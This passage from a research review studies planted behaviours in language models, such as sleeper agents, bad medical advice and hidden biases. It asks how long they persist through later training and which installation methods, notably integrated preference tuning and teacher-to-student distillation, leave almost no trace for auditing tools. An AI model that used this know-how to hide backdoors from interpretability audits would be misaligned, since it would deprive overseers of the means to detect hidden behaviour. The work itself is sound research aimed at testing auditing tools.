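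*Representational Inertia* (2026) suggests how a model could return so easily to its original behaviour. It replaced the internal states of models that had learned a new behaviour, partway through the network, with those of the original model. The remaining layers then produced the original behaviour, even though they had been fine-tuned. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice gave safe advice again. The original way of responding was evidently still available to these layers, so a small amount of further training might be enough to bring it back, though the experiment did not test that directly.

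Other results are harder to reconcile with elasticity, which predicts that more thorough alignment leads to faster reversion. In the 70B sleeper agents, more installation training generally made the behaviour last longer. Among the 15 behaviours in the 8B model, extra training made no clear difference after a certain point. A general pull towards pretraining also doesn't explain why a behaviour would disappear and then return during the same run of harmless training.

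The choice of training method is the biggest difficulty. In the technical report, DPO meant to restore models' original behaviour after a new one had recently been installed usually had almost no effect, while SFT with the same aim worked well. Each model had the same amount of pretraining in both cases, so that can't explain the difference.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes a more specific version of the theory, in which the later examples most responsible for reversion are those with large gradients, where the model's predictions differ most from the training text. This could help explain why training on another model's answers is often so damaging. If it is right, a developer could protect an installed behaviour by filtering out those examples. This version would not explain the wash-out in Qwen3-32B, where the later examples were the model's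 own answers and should have been close to its predictions. Elasticity describes many of these results reasonably well, but it doesn't reliably predict which behaviours will last.

### Integrated and follow-on preference tuning

Nobody appears to have compared how well behaviours installed by integrated and follow-on preference tuning survive later training. Szablewski and colleagues matched the two methods on behaviour rate but did not train the models further. Some indirect evidence suggests that behaviours from a main preference stage can last. The sycophancy that OLMo 3 7B picked up during its ordinary DPO stage remained high through reinforcement learning. But that behaviour came from the developer's own data, and there was no follow-on version for comparison.

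The behaviour may survive better after integrated tuning than after follow-on tuning. Integrated tuning teaches it alongside a lot of ordinary data, much as replay does, and replay seems to improve survival. Follow-on tuning installs it in a short burst at the very end, and the model may lose it just as quickly. But each behaviour pair changes the weights much less in an integrated run, so later training might remove the behaviour more easily, even if both methods produce it at the same rate.

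The released submarine models would be a good starting point for a direct test. Both kinds should go through the same later training, with the same learning rate and at least three runs per condition. OLMo's public DPO checkpoint, which has been through the main preference stage but was not trained on submarine data, can serve as the original model for both.

| Later training | What it would show |
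|---|---|
| OLMo's own answers to general prompts | Wash-out from harmless SFT |
| OLMo's original reinforcement-learning stages | Survival through the rest of the normal pipeline |
| Ordinary answers about military matters | Survival under mild opposing pressure |

The researchers should measure submarine mentions, general knowledge and chat quality throughout, then compare $S_t$ at equal amounts of later training. They should also include the follow-on models trained with unrelated data, to see whether mixing alone improves survival. They could add another integrated run with all the submarine pairs at the end of the main stage. If the behaviour faded as fast in that run as it did after follow-on training, the timing of the data would be a more likely cause than the amount of ordinary data around it.

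The submarine behaviour is the best one to test because integrated tuning raised its rate by about 60 points. With 435 test prompts and one response to each, the standard error of $S_t$ would be about 5 percentage points if half of the effect remained, so the test could detect a difference of about 15 points between two models. The installed effect for Italian food was only 8.5 points, and the standard error would be nearly four times as large. The researchers would need many more responses to get a useful estimate for that behaviour.

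## Does the method leave a readable trace inside the model?

Model organisms are a fair test of auditing tools only if the planted behaviour is about as hard to find as one that arose in ordinary training. Some installation methods leave an unusually clear trace in the model's internal states, and a tool that does well by reading this trace could fail on a commercial model without one. The behaviour, the base model and the tool also affect how clear the trace is. Integrated preference tuning and training on another model's answers usually make a behaviour's trace harder to read.

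### Tools for reading internal states

A model has an internal state $h_{\ell,j}$, a long list of numbers, at each layer $\ell$ for each token $j$. In these terms, the activation difference is

$$\delta_{\ell,j} = h^{\text{changed}}_{\ell,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{\ell,j}$$

Averaging it over thousands of texts cancels most of what is specific to any one text and leaves the shift that training added everywhere.

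The logit lens treats a state, or a difference between states, as if it came from the last layer, and turns it into probabilities for the next token. It often works poorly in early layers, where the model represents information differently. The Jacobian lens corrects for this with

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

which estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ would alter the final state. At the last layer the two lenses give the same result. For steering, the researchers use a scaled-up activation difference as the added direction, which exaggerates whatever the training added. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take internal states as input and describe in words what they contain.

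### Traces on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others gave bad advice, kept a word secret or expressed a love of cats. The researchers measured how middle-layer activations differed before and after finetuning, and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens over 10,000 unrelated web passages. Wang and colleagues later adopted this test.

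Between 20% and 80% of the words they decoded from these averages were relevant to the training, depending on the model and the type of training. Steering also revealed what a model had been trained on. When they steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke, it wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

They then asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained to do. In one setup, GPT-5 received the decoded words and steered answers, while in another it could only chat with the models.

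| Auditor | Messages allowed | Found the broad purpose | Found most details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For a model with false beliefs about cakes, finding the broad purpose could mean noticing only that the training was about baking.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. The trace of narrow training was still visible when the researchers compared the finished models with versions from before any chat training. That difference includes everything the models learned in becoming assistants, but the auditor did about as well as before in tests of five sets of false facts on two models. A tool that finds a planted behaviour this way has therefore been tested on a much stronger signal than ordinary post-training seems to leave.

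### Why the trace appears

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by leaning towards baking all the time, even where nothing calls for it. To test this, they replaced the part of the changed model's state that lies along the average difference $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the original model's state:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{changed}} - \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}\big(h^{\text{changed}} - h^{\text{original}}\big)$$

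Replacing the lean raised the loss on the training documents in all three models tested, so the lean had been helping the models predict that text. On ordinary web text, replacing it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, so the lean had been making their predictions worse. In Gemma 3 1B, the loss on web text rose slightly, but replacing other directions had a similar effect, so that result is weak evidence either way.

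This explanation fits the clinical models that Wang and colleagues trained to show demographic biases. On average, no more than about 1% of the words decoded from their activation differences related to the planted bias, even when the training data included no chat. The loss covered only the answer to a multiple-choice question, and a constant lean towards medicine would not help a model choose between the options. The share of relevant words was also low, averaging 1.4%, for the Pando models, which had learned to reply "yes" or "no".

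Training on synthetic documents left a much more readable trace in the OLMo cake models. When Wang and colleagues applied the same test to them, 22.5% and 25.2% of the decoded words were relevant for the two models trained on documents, compared with at most 0.13% for the other five. A document has no user prompt to establish its subject, so a leaning towards baking should help the model predict the opening. In a demonstration about cakes, the prompt has already mentioned cakes, so the model can predict the response without that leaning. This can't be the whole explanation, because Minder and colleagues also found clear traces in models trained on conversations.

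A model with almost no activation trace can still be easy to audit. Whenever the clinical models chose the biased answer, Wang and colleagues checked whether the written reasoning openly used the patient's race, sex or age. It did so in 79% of cases for race bias, 44% for gender bias and 9% for age bias. An auditor that could only chat with the models did better on those that stated the bias more often (rank correlation of 0.79).

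### The same behaviour installed in seven ways

Szablewski and colleagues applied all four tools to the models they had matched for behaviour rate. The effect of the training method is easier to see in these models.

For the oracles and steering, a language model that hadn't been told the behaviour saw the tool's output and guessed what training had added, and another model graded the guess. For the two lenses, a judge that had been told the behaviour picked out the related words among the top 100, and the score was their combined probability. The lens tests were easier because the judge didn't have to guess the behaviour from the words. In each case the comparison model was the checkpoint from before the main preference stage, so every difference included the effects of that stage as well as the planted behaviour.

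For every behaviour on both base models, integrated preference tuning had the lowest or second-lowest score under oracles and steering, or came very close. On average, the oracles identified the behaviour 10.8% of the time in the integrated models, compared with 41.1% across all directly trained models.

Italian food was an exception under the logit lens. The integrated OLMo model scored highest of the seven, with related words receiving 2.4% of the probability at the middle layer. However, the researchers report that middle-layer readings for this behaviour did not rise above their estimate of noise, so the exception is weak evidence that integrated tuning can make a behaviour easier to read.

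In the submarine models, the result can depend greatly on where a researcher looks. The table gives the combined probability of submarine-related words under the logit lens for OLMo models with similar behaviour rates.

| Recipe | Behaviour rate | Second-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference tuning | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Follow-on preference tuning, mixed data | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
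| Follow-on preference tuning, behaviour data only | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations, behaviour data only | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

At the last layer, the model trained only on demonstrations was about 20 times as easy to read as the integrated model. One layer earlier, it was the hardest of the five models to read. The main results use each model's best layer. This is reasonable for comparing recipes, but it makes the tools look better than they would in an audit, because an auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to trust.

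The ranking of the recipes also changed with the behaviour and the base model. The rankings on OLMo and Gemma were similar for Italian food but clearly different for the cake facts. Submarine models trained on fully generated text were generally harder to read than those trained on rewritten chat data, although Szablewski and colleagues did not establish which feature of the text caused the difference.

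These differences seem less likely to come from chance variation in training, because retraining the OLMo cake models twice with the data in a different order changed most scores very little. But the cake facts were hard to read under most recipes, which left less room for the scores to vary, and the researchers did not repeat this check for the other behaviours.

### Reading a model without its original

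An auditor of a commercial model may have no earlier version to compare it with. When Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the submarine models' own states, related words never received more than 0.1% of the probability, compared with up to 68.7% when they applied it to the differences.

With a comparison model, oracle accuracy on Italian food varied widely between recipes, but without one it was roughly the same for all of them. Integrated tuning's advantage as a harder test may therefore apply mainly to tools that compare two models.

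The choice of comparison model matters too. The researchers repeated some tests using, as the comparison, a model that had been through the ordinary preference stage without the behaviour data. Oracle and steering results were often similar to the main ones, but logit-lens results changed greatly.

### Does unrelated data hide the trace?

Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text with 40,000 synthetic documents to test whether unrelated data could prevent the trace. One web passage for every ten documents weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of each, the auditor could no longer reliably identify even the broad purpose. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace was gone at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model had also learned the false facts less well. The researchers advise builders of model organisms to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the behaviour.

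The matched models give less reason for confidence that mixing makes the trace harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues made eight comparisons between OLMo models trained with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. Mixing substantially lowered oracle accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Mixed models tended to be harder to read under the logit lens, but many of the scores were too close to noise to compare. In the activation test by Wang and colleagues, mixing didn't make the document-trained cake models harder to read. The share of relevant words was 25.2% with mixed data and 22.5% without it.

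Differences in behaviour strength may explain part of the disagreement. Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed, so adding web text could weaken the false beliefs along with the trace. Szablewski and colleagues instead adjusted the training to keep the behaviour rates similar. Behaviour strength doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because in Minder and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma models the trace shrank a lot while the beliefs weakened much less.

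The kind of unrelated text mixed into the training data could also matter. Minder and colleagues mixed in web text and looked for the trace in web text too, so their models may have learned not to lean towards baking on ordinary web pages while still doing so elsewhere. Szablewski and colleagues collected their activation differences mainly from chat data. Measuring the same mixed models on both kinds of text would show whether the kind of text matters. On current evidence, a model organism trained on mixed data is not necessarily a harder test, and general chat data can leave a recognisable style in the model's reasoning text.

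### Students that learn from another model

Readability fell most when Szablewski and colleagues used the trained models as teachers for fresh students. The oracles identified the behaviour in students 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly, even though both groups showed the behaviour at similar rates.

The teacher's own training made a large difference.

| Model | Average oracle accuracy |
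|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Students of demonstration-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of follow-on preference-tuned teachers | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated preference-tuned teachers | 4.8% |

The last two figures are close to the tool's error rate. When the judges looked for the wrong behaviour in a model, they still reported finding it up to roughly 3–6% of the time at the middle layer, mostly because of a single prompt about intelligent machines. So these students are difficult tests, and they can take little compute to train. An integrated run took about four hours on four H100 processors, whereas follow-on training took about half an hour on one A100, and a student needs only another short run after that.

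Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easy to read partly because their training text, which Gemini wrote or rewrote, is stylistically unnatural. In a student's training text, the behaviour instead appears as part of the teacher's ordinary way of answering. The differences between teachers fit this account reasonably well, since a teacher trained on Gemini's demonstrations probably copies more of Gemini's style, and so passes more of it on to its student, than one trained on preference pairs.

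Other evidence is harder to reconcile with it. The teacher and student always came from different model families, so even the teacher's ordinary style differed from the student's. Students also remained fairly easy to read when their teachers had only been instructed to show the behaviour, though some of these students showed it on unrelated prompts or revealed it in their ordinary output.

Dilution could also contribute to the overall drop. The researchers kept all of a teacher's answers to trigger prompts, whether or not they showed the behaviour. Only about one in eight of the answers used to train an Italian-food student therefore showed the preference, whereas every demonstration used in direct training did. However, dilution doesn't explain why students of different kinds of teacher differ so much.

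Two changes to the students' training data would help separate these explanations. One would have Gemini paraphrase the teacher's answers without changing how often the behaviour appears. If unnatural style causes the trace, these students should become easier to read. The other would keep the teacher's wording but use only answers that show the behaviour. If the trace returned in these students instead, dilution would be the better explanation. All the students would need similar behaviour rates, so training on the filtered answers would probably have to stop earlier.

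### Are models closer to the original harder to read?

Wang and colleagues found that model organisms that had changed less in other respects tended to be easier to audit with one tool, the logit lens. They reran the logit lens and the oracles on 19 of the OLMo models and compared the results with the models' other test scores, after removing the average differences between the three behaviours. The logit lens's success on a model's own states had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, 0.61 with chat quality and 0.58 with natural reasoning text.

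The result did not hold in the other tests. The correlation with MMLU was only 0.16 when the logit lens was applied to activation differences, and the oracles showed no significant relationship, whether or not a comparison model was used.

Most of the correlation also reflects the training method. The DPO models, which had kept more general knowledge than the SFT models, were also easier to read with this version of the logit lens. A randomly chosen DPO model has a higher logit-lens score than a randomly chosen SFT model 96% of the time. Better general knowledge may therefore have nothing to do with how readable a model is. The readings were also very faint, as the same kind of reading gave submarine words less than 0.1% of the probability.

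The Pando models provide some independent support. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with DPO, the models whose MMLU and chat scores improved most also tended to become easier to audit with the logit lens. Among the released models, those with higher scores tended to be easier to audit even when the auditor had no tool and saw only ten of the model's answers. This happened because a simple hidden rule is easier to guess, and learning it lowers the scores less. Comparing each model before and after retraining avoids this misleading pattern.

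In the clinical models, there was no consistent relationship between a model's performance and the number of relevant words the Jacobian lens found. Among models with the race bias, the lens found more relevant words in those with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but among models with the gender bias, it found fewer in those with better chat quality (-0.40). Keeping a model close to its original is still sensible for other reasons, but it doesn't reliably make the model a harder or easier test for interpretability tools.

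### What can models this small show?

Minder and colleagues found readable traces in models with up to 32 billion weights, so the traces are not limited to small models. The evidence comparing installation methods is weaker, because it covers two models with about one billion weights each and three harmless behaviours. Models this small probably can't support the behaviours auditors care about most, such as sophisticated deception.

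Although the study used only two small models, it shows that a tool's score on a single model organism can be badly misleading. The same behaviour, at about the same rate, was easy to find when installed with one training method and nearly undetectable when installed with another. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing each tool on several behaviours and several training methods, with matched behaviour rates.

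The size and order of the differences are much less likely to carry over to larger models, because the order already changed between two models of similar size. Demonstrations also may not always leave the clearer trace. In the clinical models, which have 8 billion weights, the activation test found almost no trace after either SFT or DPO. But those models used adapters and very short answers, and none had integrated preference tuning.

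Another open question is whether stronger behaviours are easier to read. The submarine habit was the most frequent of the three behaviours and generally one of the easier ones to read, but it also has a more distinctive vocabulary than a preference for Italian food. Installing each behaviour at several rates would separate the effect of frequency from that of vocabulary.

Even integrated preference tuning may be too easy a test. It adds the behaviour in only one stage of training, and Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned in earlier stages to be harder to detect. Researchers could check this by using OLMo's public data and checkpoints to plant the same behaviour during pretraining, SFT or DPO, then comparing how well the tools detect it.
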